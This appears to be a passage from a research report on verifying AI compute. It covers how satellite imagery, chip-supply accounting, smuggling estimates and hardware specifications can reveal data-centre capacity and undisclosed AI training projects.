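The November figure is partly a forecast. In March, building 8 looked roughly like building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to start operating. But Epoch AI now dates building 3's start to late May, which is an interval of eight months and would mean building 8 starts in late November. Oracle has given no date for the last two buildings, so a quarter of the site's listed capacity has no direct confirmation.

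### How far the estimates can be off

The specifications of cooling products suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity may be twice the model's figure or half of it. Much depends on how fast the operator runs the fans, as Jacobs explains in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. When it compared the model's results with other figures, such as estimates based on the number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of those figures. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the same reference data. More cautiously, Epoch AI says that 80% of its estimates of IT power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a true value between 71 and 140 MW.

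Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and calculated a capacity of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch AI counted several buildings that were not for AI. After an industry expert pointed this out, it cut the site's projected capacity from 1.2 to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, according to its *Changelog*.

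Operators also replace equipment. At Colossus 1, xAI replaced its chillers with cooling towers between September 2025 and February 2026. A count of all the cooling equipment visible during the change would have included chillers that were about to be removed. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of IT power from 340 to 268 MW during the work and raised it again in November, though xAI may not have added or removed any chips.

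An estimate of computing capacity based on power can be wrong even when the power estimate is right. In November 2026, Epoch AI revised the mix of chips it assumed at a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China. Its *AI data centers updates* records that the power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimate of computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst comparing the two capacity estimates with a fixed plan might have found a large surplus before the revision and none after it.

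At Horinger, another Huawei site, Epoch AI's cooling estimate was 286 MW. The substation could supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The three power figures are fairly close, but they are weak evidence of computing capacity, which also depends on the efficiency of the chips. Xataka cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. At that ratio, a Chinese data centre may supply only 40% of the computing of an American one with the same power.

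### Colossus and Ajman from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what analysts can learn from ordinary satellite photographs of two data centres, Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, and one in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its author, a trained image analyst, had previously worked on Epoch AI's database, including its images of Colossus, so the study illustrates Epoch AI's method more than it independently tests it.

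At Colossus, the cooling equipment implied a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The range fits 450 MW as well as it fits 300 MW, so the estimate could not have shown whether xAI had understated its capacity by a third. The substations gave a better estimate. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 and 150 MW, and a third looked about as large as the second, which implied another 150 MW. The utility's announcement in May 2025 confirmed this.

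Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, cites Epoch AI's earlier figure of 425 MW for Colossus 1 as proof that Epoch AI's method does not work. The newsletter puts the site's capacity at around 300 MW, and Anthropic, which now rents the site, says it is more than 300 MW. But 425 MW is exactly 1.25 times Epoch AI's current estimate of the site's IT power, so the dispute may come from comparing facility power with IT power.

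xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, so an estimate based on the permits would have missed more than half of them. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. However, the breach concerned air pollution rules, and the turbines were in plain view. They were evidence that xAI wanted electricity quickly, and it was already publicly known that the company was training large models there.

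Khazna, the largest builder of data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data centre in Ajman. A free satellite image from the day before confirmed this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that the foundations were still unfinished. The eighteen days between the image and the announcement do not explain the discrepancy, because what looked like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The author acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but thinks the announcement was either optimistic or timed for publicity.

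Khazna first promised that the Ajman data centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. By April 2025, it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026. An observer who trusted the first date would have counted 100 MW of capacity at Ajman more than a year too early.

The study finds satellite images much better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes outside except the cars. Clouds can hide a site for long periods, a recent sharp image may cost several thousand dollars, and a nearby substation may supply a different customer. Images taken before the foundations are covered may show how many rows of servers the hall will hold.

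### Announced, built, powered and filled

Announced capacity is normally that of the finished project. Before the data centre can do any computing, contractors have to build it and install the cooling, a utility or private power plant has to supply electricity, and the owner has to install and test the chips. Capacity may therefore be announced, built, powered or filled with working chips, and only capacity that has reached the last stage can train a model.

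In April 2026, Stargate's seven American sites had more than 9 GW of planned facility power, enough for about 20 million H100-equivalents. Six of the sites had no working capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the seventh, Abilene, had 0.6 GW, because four of its buildings looked complete. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW of IT power was operational, and Epoch AI halved its estimate to about 0.3 GW. An image from March had shown fewer cars beside the two new buildings than beside the two working ones, a small clue that the new buildings might not be operating. In May, Where's Your Ed At reported, citing people with direct knowledge of the site, that a third building was finished but had barely any equipment inside.

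An observer who mistook the 9 GW for present capacity would have estimated that OpenAI had nearly twelve times the 1.7 million H100-equivalents it probably had in total at the end of 2025. No plan for 2026 could have explained so many chips, so the observer might have concluded that OpenAI was hiding an enormous project, even though most of the chips did not yet exist.

Some announced projects have hardly begun. In April 2026 Fermi America, a data centre developer in Texas, stated on its website that the first stage of construction was complete. Cleanview, a company that tracks such projects, found from satellite images that none of the buildings had started to go up and that work had stopped. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* explains that Fermi could not raise the money to build because it had no tenant.

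Developers may also describe a partly working site as if it were finished. Amazon called Project Rainier, its data centre for Anthropic in Indiana, "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of 30 planned buildings were working, according to Where's Your Ed At. The site then grew quickly, and in late November 2026 it was the largest that Epoch AI knew of, with 1,037 MW of IT power.

SpaceX has 89 gas turbines at Colossus 2 that could generate about 2.5 GW. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that emissions rules will eventually limit SpaceX to about 1.24 GW from its own turbines, and that it has promised to phase out the extra ones by July 2027. Counting the turbines would therefore overstate the site's power supply in later years, unless the grid makes up the difference.

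The opposite mistake is to treat capacity as missing because nobody can find it. Microsoft said it had added about a gigawatt in each of two successive quarters, but the newsletter Where's Your Ed At could trace only about 342 MW at the company's two best-known AI sites. The newsletter relied partly on permits for backup generators, which can understate the largest sites, and its total left out any capacity Microsoft rents from other companies. It put the Fairwater site in Atlanta at around 225 MW in May, and by late November Epoch AI put the site at 636 MW of IT power. Some of that difference must be new construction, but an observer could easily have mistaken the rest for evidence that Microsoft was exaggerating.

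Even careful forecasts have tended to give dates that are too early. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted when several sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. It forecast that Amazon's site in Indiana would do so in January 2026, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* dates this to March. Colossus 2, forecast for February, passed 1 GW between April and June, according to Epoch AI's later figures. Abilene, forecast for July, had only about 0.88 GW in September. Epoch AI, which depends on occasional filings and new images, notes that its milestones are the earliest dates at which it expects a site to reach a threshold. For the Shackelford County site, it now allows six months between the end of construction and full operation.

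An observer can reduce these errors by comparing capacity and plans for the same date. If a company expects 9 GW in 2029, the relevant plan is the one for 2029, however vague. Epoch AI estimates that even a filled data centre typically uses an average of only 60–80% of its power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Upper and lower limits

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of little use for tracking the spread of computing power, because it is difficult to determine the number, type and power consumption of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists, which reports their argument, concedes that images cannot show chips but says that analysts can still use them to verify construction and broadly estimate capacity.

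Heim and Pilz still seem right about the type of chip, as the revision at Wuhu shows, and an observer who does not know the type cannot know the number either. Their objection about power is now somewhat weaker. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated that they could support 200 MW. SpaceX later disclosed about 210 MW for the servers in the first cluster there. But both figures describe how much power the site could draw, and an ordinary photograph does not show how much it was drawing on a given day.

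An estimate of a data centre's capacity is often enough to refute a claim about it. In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world". Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. The cooling in place was enough for about 350 MW, according to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026). SpaceX later reported in a filing that the servers in the first two clusters together accounted for about 430 MW, which supported Epoch AI's assessment. Epoch AI dates the second of these clusters to April.

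Cooling was decisive in that case because it sets an upper limit on how many chips can run, provided the analyst has found all the cooling equipment. Anyone who suspects undisclosed development needs a lower limit instead, the minimum number of chips that must be running. Cooling doesn't establish one, since a building with cooling for 100 MW may contain 50,000 chips or none. Owners sometimes supply the lower limit themselves, as Oracle did when it told investors it had delivered six buildings in Abilene to its customer.

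Thermal images might provide a measure of a data centre's operating capacity without the owner's help, since working chips give off heat whatever they are computing. SatVu, which sells such images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its satellites can detect when a site starts up. SynMax, which also sells monitoring, took thermal images of Abilene from drones and concluded that the first two buildings were fully operational. It cites a report that both had come online on July 31, 2025, but Epoch AI does not count the second as fully operational until December. Both dates could be right if Oracle switched the second building on in July and spent the next five months filling it with chips.

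## Finding undeclared sites and tracing chips to their users

Satellite photographs and thermal images help only once an observer knows where to look. A developer could have a data centre that nobody has reported, or rent chips in someone else's building. An observer can estimate how much computing could be missing from a list of known sites by counting the chips that manufacturers have sold.

### Counting from the supply side

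AI chips come from very few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Total production is therefore easier to estimate than the holdings of any one company, and a subtraction gives the number of chips without a known owner:

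Untraced chips = chips sold − chips traced to an owner

Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of chips sold at 20.2 million and the number traced to a company at 15.7 million, which leaves 4.5 million. (They write of chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents.) About 1.12 million of the remainder went to companies in China that the data don't identify. The other 3.36 million went to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

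Epoch AI, which produced the underlying figures, traces chips mainly by dividing chip companies' revenue among their customers. Nobody followed individual chips from the factory to a building. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Epoch AI compares those shares with what the customers say they spend on equipment and buildings. For most of 2025, it assigned 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13% to Meta, and about 9% each to Amazon and Google. This method can estimate how many chips Microsoft bought, but not where Microsoft put them.

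The remainder is also sensitive to small errors in much larger numbers. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its category for other owners, which inflated that category by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was only about 5% of the world total, but about as large as the entire amount that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unexplained.

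These figures go out of date quickly. The stock of about 20 million covers sales only to the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. An observer who compares this year's known clusters with last year's production will underestimate how much could be hidden.

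### Untraced chips and smuggled chips

Most untraced chips probably have ordinary owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Owners of the rest include dozens of smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, and national projects outside the United States, which supplied 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year. Outsiders know most about the owners that have to report to investors. Epoch AI could estimate that CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 852,000 H100-equivalents because the company publishes its power capacity every quarter. A private company with the same chips might be counted only in the remainder, even if it had not tried to hide anything.

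Some owners do want to stay unknown. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have met some of the demand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and roughly a third of China's.

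Epoch AI reached this figure by averaging two estimates. The first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000, but the result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI put anywhere from 10% to 80%. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles and gave a median of 700,000. Epoch AI notes that averaging the two raises the median and narrows the interval. The combined range therefore somewhat understates the uncertainty.

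Other estimates overlap with this one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these data patchy and probably unreliable. Using wider evidence, it estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. However, ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent studies.

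Customs records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The same subtraction can be done for a single owner, such as Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inventory of the company's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. They may have gone to China, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed has a web of owners who may have ties to China, so it is hard to establish even who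 would have decided to send the chips there.

Smuggled chips aren't necessarily part of a secret AI project. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one broker arranged a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. Many such buyers could own 660,000 H100-equivalents between them without any having a cluster large enough to train a leading model. A single buyer with all of them would have had about as much computing capacity as xAI did at the time, and the total alone doesn't show which is the case.

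A traced chip may still be doing undisclosed work. Koopmanschap and Barten's limit of about a million applies to clusters whose owner is unknown. A well-known company could have a much larger cluster at an unreported site, and its chips would all be among the 15.7 million. Researchers have located far fewer chips than they have traced to owners. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 15% as the share of the world's stock at sites Epoch AI had identified. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that this share had risen to 44%, at 86 sites, by September 2026.

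### Owners, operators and users

A chip's owner, operator and user may be different companies. The owner paid for it, the operator runs the machines, and the user decides what they compute. Inferring undisclosed development requires knowing about the user, but sales figures help identify the owner and satellite images help locate the building. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented computing as belonging to the cloud company that provides it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in its figures. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, in H100-equivalents, to compare the computing capacity each company owned at the end of 2025 with the capacity its leading AI developer used.

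| Company | Owned | Used by its AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | probably less than half of Google's total |
| Meta | about 2.3 million | perhaps half of Meta's own, plus some rented |
| OpenAI | almost none | about 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | almost none | 1 million or more |
| xAI | about 550,000 | 600,000 to 700,000 |

Anyone who used the first column to look for hidden projects would think that Google and Meta had far too many chips and that OpenAI had too few to train its models.

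A data centre's owner and user can be different companies, with others in between. Microsoft rents some computing from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of the sites that xAI uses. The user may be uncertain even for a well-studied building. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the site's capacity as 199,000 H100-equivalents and its owner as Google, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Users also change, and records may not show when. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centres over time lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, long before Anthropic rented the site.

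A chip's user may be in a different country from the chip. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the report. Renting chips abroad in this way is generally legal for Chinese companies under US export rules, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes it. Even a complete list of the chips in China would therefore understate the computing capacity available to Chinese developers.

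Analysts have to estimate a user's computing capacity from what the user discloses or what it pays. Epoch AI tried both methods for OpenAI. For the end of 2025, disclosed power capacity implied 1.74 million H100-equivalents and reported spending on cloud services implied 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, so whether an observer found a surplus could have depended on the method. The evidence for Anthropic conflicts more. OpenAI's memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, while press reports put Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at only 42% of OpenAI's. Both could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

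Analysts can check such estimates against a cloud company's supply of chips, because its customers can't together use more chips than it has. Epoch AI assumed that about half of Anthropic's capacity came from Amazon's Trainium2 chips. That would have been about 58% of all the Trainium2 capacity Amazon had deployed, which is plausible for Amazon's largest outside customer for these chips. A share above 100% would have meant that at least one of the estimates was wrong.

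### How small a site can be and still be found

The smaller an unreported site is, the harder it is to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the computers and their immediate equipment fit in roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to attract attention.

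A site a tenth of that size can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100-equivalents, a satellite would photograph nothing distinctive, because the computers fit in a 12-metre container with the same sort of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

The main test of this limit is a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. Only four were below, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. These misses show that small sites are hard to recognise, but the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test cannot show at what size the difficulty begins. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies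 may be able to find smaller sites.

The usefulness of a search also depends on how often the program mistakes an ordinary building for a data centre. If it made this mistake for one building in a thousand, a search of five million commercial buildings would produce 5,000 false leads. Somebody would have to check each one against other evidence, such as permits or electricity records.

Electricity records have a similar problem. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A steady load of 10 MW would narrow the search but wouldn't by itself identify an AI site. Unusual cooling equipment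 at the same site would narrow the search further.

Ten megawatts corresponds only roughly to 10,000 H100-equivalents. By Epoch AI's figures for IT power, 10 MW would run about 6,900 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal about 12,000 H100s. More efficient chips fit more computing under the same physical limit.

Knowing which photograph to examine is also harder than recognising a data centre in one. Epoch AI finds its sites through company announcements, news, outside databases and social media as well as satellite images. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it says that some data centres are so obscure that they appear in no news story, rumour or database, and that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. According to Epoch AI, the 99 sites in a later version of its database had 20.4 GW of facility power in total, or about 206 MW each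 on average. Public researchers may therefore overlook sites well above 10 MW because nobody has drawn attention to them.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A larger site could escape notice if it were deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal and describe the whole range as very uncertain.

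### What fits below the detection limit

A site at the 10 MW limit can do a good deal of training. Using 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent and 40% utilisation, as before, the time for a run of 10^25 FLOP is

10^25 / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes ten times as long, or about 289 days. The table extends the calculation to smaller and larger sites.

| Training run | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
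|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

Whether the detection limit is low enough depends on what the observer is looking for. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which a site at the limit could reach in a month. But the same site would be far behind the leading developers. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was about 86 million chip-hours, which would take 10,000 H100s almost a year.

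Proposed international agreements differ just as widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computing, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Inspectors enforcing the lowest limit would have to look for sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which look like any other commercial building and could exceed it in a month. With a limit of 10^27, they could mostly ignore such sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that any limit will have to fall over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability. Inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites.

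The times in the table cover only the final run. At MiniMax, experiments took 3.4 times as much chip time as the final run. If a hidden project had the same ratio, and its final run used 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100-equivalents, the whole project would take about 127 days on those chips. A developer that also had a declared data centre might do the experiments there.

Counting chips would not reveal a site of this size. Ten thousand H100-equivalents are 0.05% of the 20.2 million sold, and the error in Epoch AI's figures for Oracle was a hundred times as large. Supply accounting can show that a hidden cluster of ten million H100-equivalents is very unlikely, but it cannot rule out many clusters of 10,000.

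### Training across several sites

Searching for large buildings works because a training run normally needs its chips close together. The chips constantly exchange results, and over slow connections they would be idle much of the time. Developers can reduce this exchange and train one model on chips in several places, though less efficiently. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that such low-bandwidth training would make limits on computing harder to enforce.

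If the capacity of the site in the example were split equally across ten sites, each would have 1,000 H100-equivalents and use only about 1 MW, a size at which Clymer's program failed. If the split halved utilisation to 20%, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 58 days instead of 29, a delay that a developer in no hurry could accept. An observer who assessed each site separately would find ten unremarkable sites, each needing about 289 days to complete the run alone.

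Splitting chips among several sites does not affect supply accounting, because ten purchases of 1,000 chips reduce the world's stock by as much as one purchase of 10,000. However, it is difficult to discover that the ten purchases are for one user. Sales records, leases and staff may connect them. The sites also have to exchange data during training, and at least some of it has to travel over external connections. In a single data centre, this traffic stays on the internal network, where outsiders cannot observe it.

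## What the type of hardware shows about its purpose

An observer may learn what kind of machines a data centre contains from a purchase order, a company statement or an employee. Simulating the weather, training a model and answering customers' questions depend on different parts of a machine, and manufacturers design for those differences. If the machines do not suit the declared purpose, the observer has reason to be suspicious. How strong that reason is depends on how badly the machines would do the declared work and whether an honest buyer might have chosen them anyway.

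### What each property suits

Numeric precision is the clearest hardware difference between scientific computing and AI. A computer can store a number in as few as 4 bits or in 64 bits, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Simulations repeat calculations so often that rounding errors can build up, and heise online's *Back to basics* describes 64-bit arithmetic as necessary for accurate physical simulations. AI models can work with much less precise numbers. Nvidia rates its newest AI chip, Rubin, at 35,000 trillion FLOP/s for training in 4-bit arithmetic and 4,000 trillion in 16-bit, but only 33 trillion in 64-bit. According to TechBriefly (2026), the four-year-old H100 was slightly faster than Rubin in 64-bit arithmetic.

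Memory size helps distinguish training from inference. Running a model in 4-bit arithmetic takes half a byte of memory per parameter, plus space for the conversations in progress. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the machine also stores how each parameter should change and how it has been changing. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 0.5 terabytes (TB) to run and 16 TB to train. Each Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes (GB) of memory, so two could hold the model for inference, while training it would take at least 56.

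Inference depends more on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the memory and the arithmetic units. Google's latest pair of chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i mainly for inference, shows how far a manufacturer will adjust a design for this. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) reports that the 8i has about a third more memory and bandwidth than the 8t and three times as much on-chip memory, but 20% less arithmetic capacity. These differences are small compared with the gap between 4-bit and 64-bit performance in Rubin.

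Links between chips are less useful evidence than they once were, because the largest models now run on many chips at once even when they only answer questions. The layout and size of the network still differ between training and answering questions. Google arranges its training chips in a three-dimensional grid, with each chip linked directly to its neighbours. That suits training, but a message between two chips in a grid of 1,024 may need 16 hops. Google's layout for the 8i cuts this to seven, because a model that reasons at length may need fast communication between any two chips. The 8i network connects at most 1,152 chips, whereas the training network can connect more than 134,000. Fast links therefore suggest training when they connect a hundred thousand chips, but not when they connect a thousand, which is normal for both uses.

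President Biden's order on AI required companies to report a cluster only if it had networking of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) as well as the required computing power (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Google's training network works out to about 350 Gbit/s per chip, and its inference chips have even faster links within their own groups, so the networking condition would now exclude few large AI sites. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists defining chip and cluster specifications for training as an unsolved problem.

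Storage is a poor indicator of training on text, because text takes up little space. The 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would take up about 62 TB at four bytes each, which fits on a few large hard drives. Images and video take far more space, and Google designed its training system to read datasets of a hundred petabytes, more than a thousand times as much. An observer who finds very large, fast storage may suspect training on video, but the absence of such storage would not rule out training on text.

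Liquid cooling distinguishes dense modern racks from older equipment, but it does not show whether they are used for training or inference. Google cools both of its new chips with liquid, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* shows that Nvidia also uses liquid cooling in its specialised inference racks.

### Five kinds of machine

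General AI accelerators fit almost any stated AI purpose. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the industry calls Nvidia's GPUs general-purpose because they can both train and run models. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page likewise offers Ironwood for training and inference, and lists the next generation, the 8t and 8i, as "coming soon." An observer who knows only that a company bought Rubin or Ironwood chips for its AI business can infer almost nothing about how it will use them.

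These accelerators are a less natural choice for scientific simulation, but buying them is still consistent with that purpose. Nvidia's software can imitate 64-bit arithmetic with lower-precision operations, which reportedly raises Rubin's 64-bit performance on matrix calculations from 33 to as much as 200 trillion FLOP/s. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, doubts that the method works well in real applications. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying that it does, because it also markets the Rubin platform for scientific supercomputers (Nvidia, 2026). Scientists also use AI, including for weather forecasts, which gives them another reason to want low-precision chips.

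A state could therefore plausibly declare a large AI cluster as a weather computer. For example, 10,000 Rubin chips have a combined peak of 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, they would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 72 days, and meteorologists could use the machine for the other 293 days of the year.

AMD's MI430X, which will not be available until 2027, would better support a stated scientific purpose. AMD estimates that the chip's 64-bit hardware will be 8.7 times as fast as Rubin's, and a buyer interested only in AI would have little reason to pay for that. Finding the chip at a site would not rule out AI, however, because AMD also advertises it for training and running AI models.

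Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX comes closest to an inference-only machine. It went into full production in August 2026, and Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) presents its chips as built to run models rather than train them. According to Nvidia, each chip has only 500 megabytes of very fast memory, with nearly eight times the bandwidth of Rubin's. Holding the 16 TB needed to train the trillion-parameter model would take 32,000 of these chips, or 125 full racks. Each rack also has 12 TB of slower memory, but training with it would give up the speed the buyer paid for. With either approach, the drawbacks are large enough that a developer with a choice of hardware would not train a large model on these racks.

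A site with LPX racks will probably also contain general accelerators. Nvidia (2026) sells the LPX as an extension of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, and the two kinds of chip share the work of producing each token. Both can use the same rack design, so a visitor looking from the aisle might not be able to tell them apart. An observer who learns that a company has bought inference chips should therefore check whether it also bought general accelerators.

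Graphics cards suit games, film effects and small AI models. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory and lacks the direct chip-to-chip links of Nvidia's data-centre products. Holding the trillion-parameter model during training would take 500 cards, which would be idle much of the time while waiting for data from one another. A developer would not choose graphics cards for a large training run if it could buy data-centre accelerators, but it might if export controls prevented that. Many small experiments fit on a single card, so a large stock of graphics cards could still support a developer's research.

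Bitcoin-mining machines, such as Bitmain's Antminers, are the only common type of computing hardware that rules out AI. Their chips compute one fixed function and cannot do the multiplications that an AI model needs. If a site contains nothing else, it is not training AI models, however much power it uses. The site could still be converted to AI later, because a mining company can remove the machines and keep the grid connection. Core Scientific, an American mining company, has converted several of its sites to house AI chips for CoreWeave.

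A declared Bitcoin mine filled with NVL72 racks would be the clearest case of hardware contradicting a stated purpose. These racks hold AI accelerators, which mine Bitcoin so inefficiently that they would lose money, so the owner is almost certainly misdescribing the site. However, the racks would not show whether the owner was training a secret model or had failed to update an old declaration.

| Hardware | Purposes it fits | Purposes it makes expensive | Purposes it rules out in practice |
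|---|---|---|---|
| General AI accelerators (Nvidia Rubin, Google Ironwood) | Training, experiments, inference | Some high-precision simulation | Bitcoin mining |
| Inference-only chips (Groq 3 LPX) | Serving customers, synthetic data | Training small models | Training the largest models |
| Scientific chips (AMD MI430X, from 2027) | Simulation, AI for science | AI with no need for 64-bit arithmetic | Bitcoin mining |
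| Graphics cards (GeForce RTX 5090) | Graphics, small models, experiments | Training large models | Bitcoin mining |
| Bitcoin miners (Antminer) | Bitcoin mining | None | All AI work |

### Two sites of equal power

Suppose two companies each operate a site with 100 MW of IT power, and both say they use it only to serve customers. One site has inference chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group but only 1 Gbit/s between a group and everything else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use groups of this size to illustrate a restriction that would permit text inference but hamper training. The other site has NVL72 racks of Nvidia's GB200, the generation before Rubin, on a fast network. At the 2.18 kW per chip derived earlier from SpaceX's filing, this second site has about 46,000 chips, enough to complete a 10^26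 FLOP training run in about 25 days.

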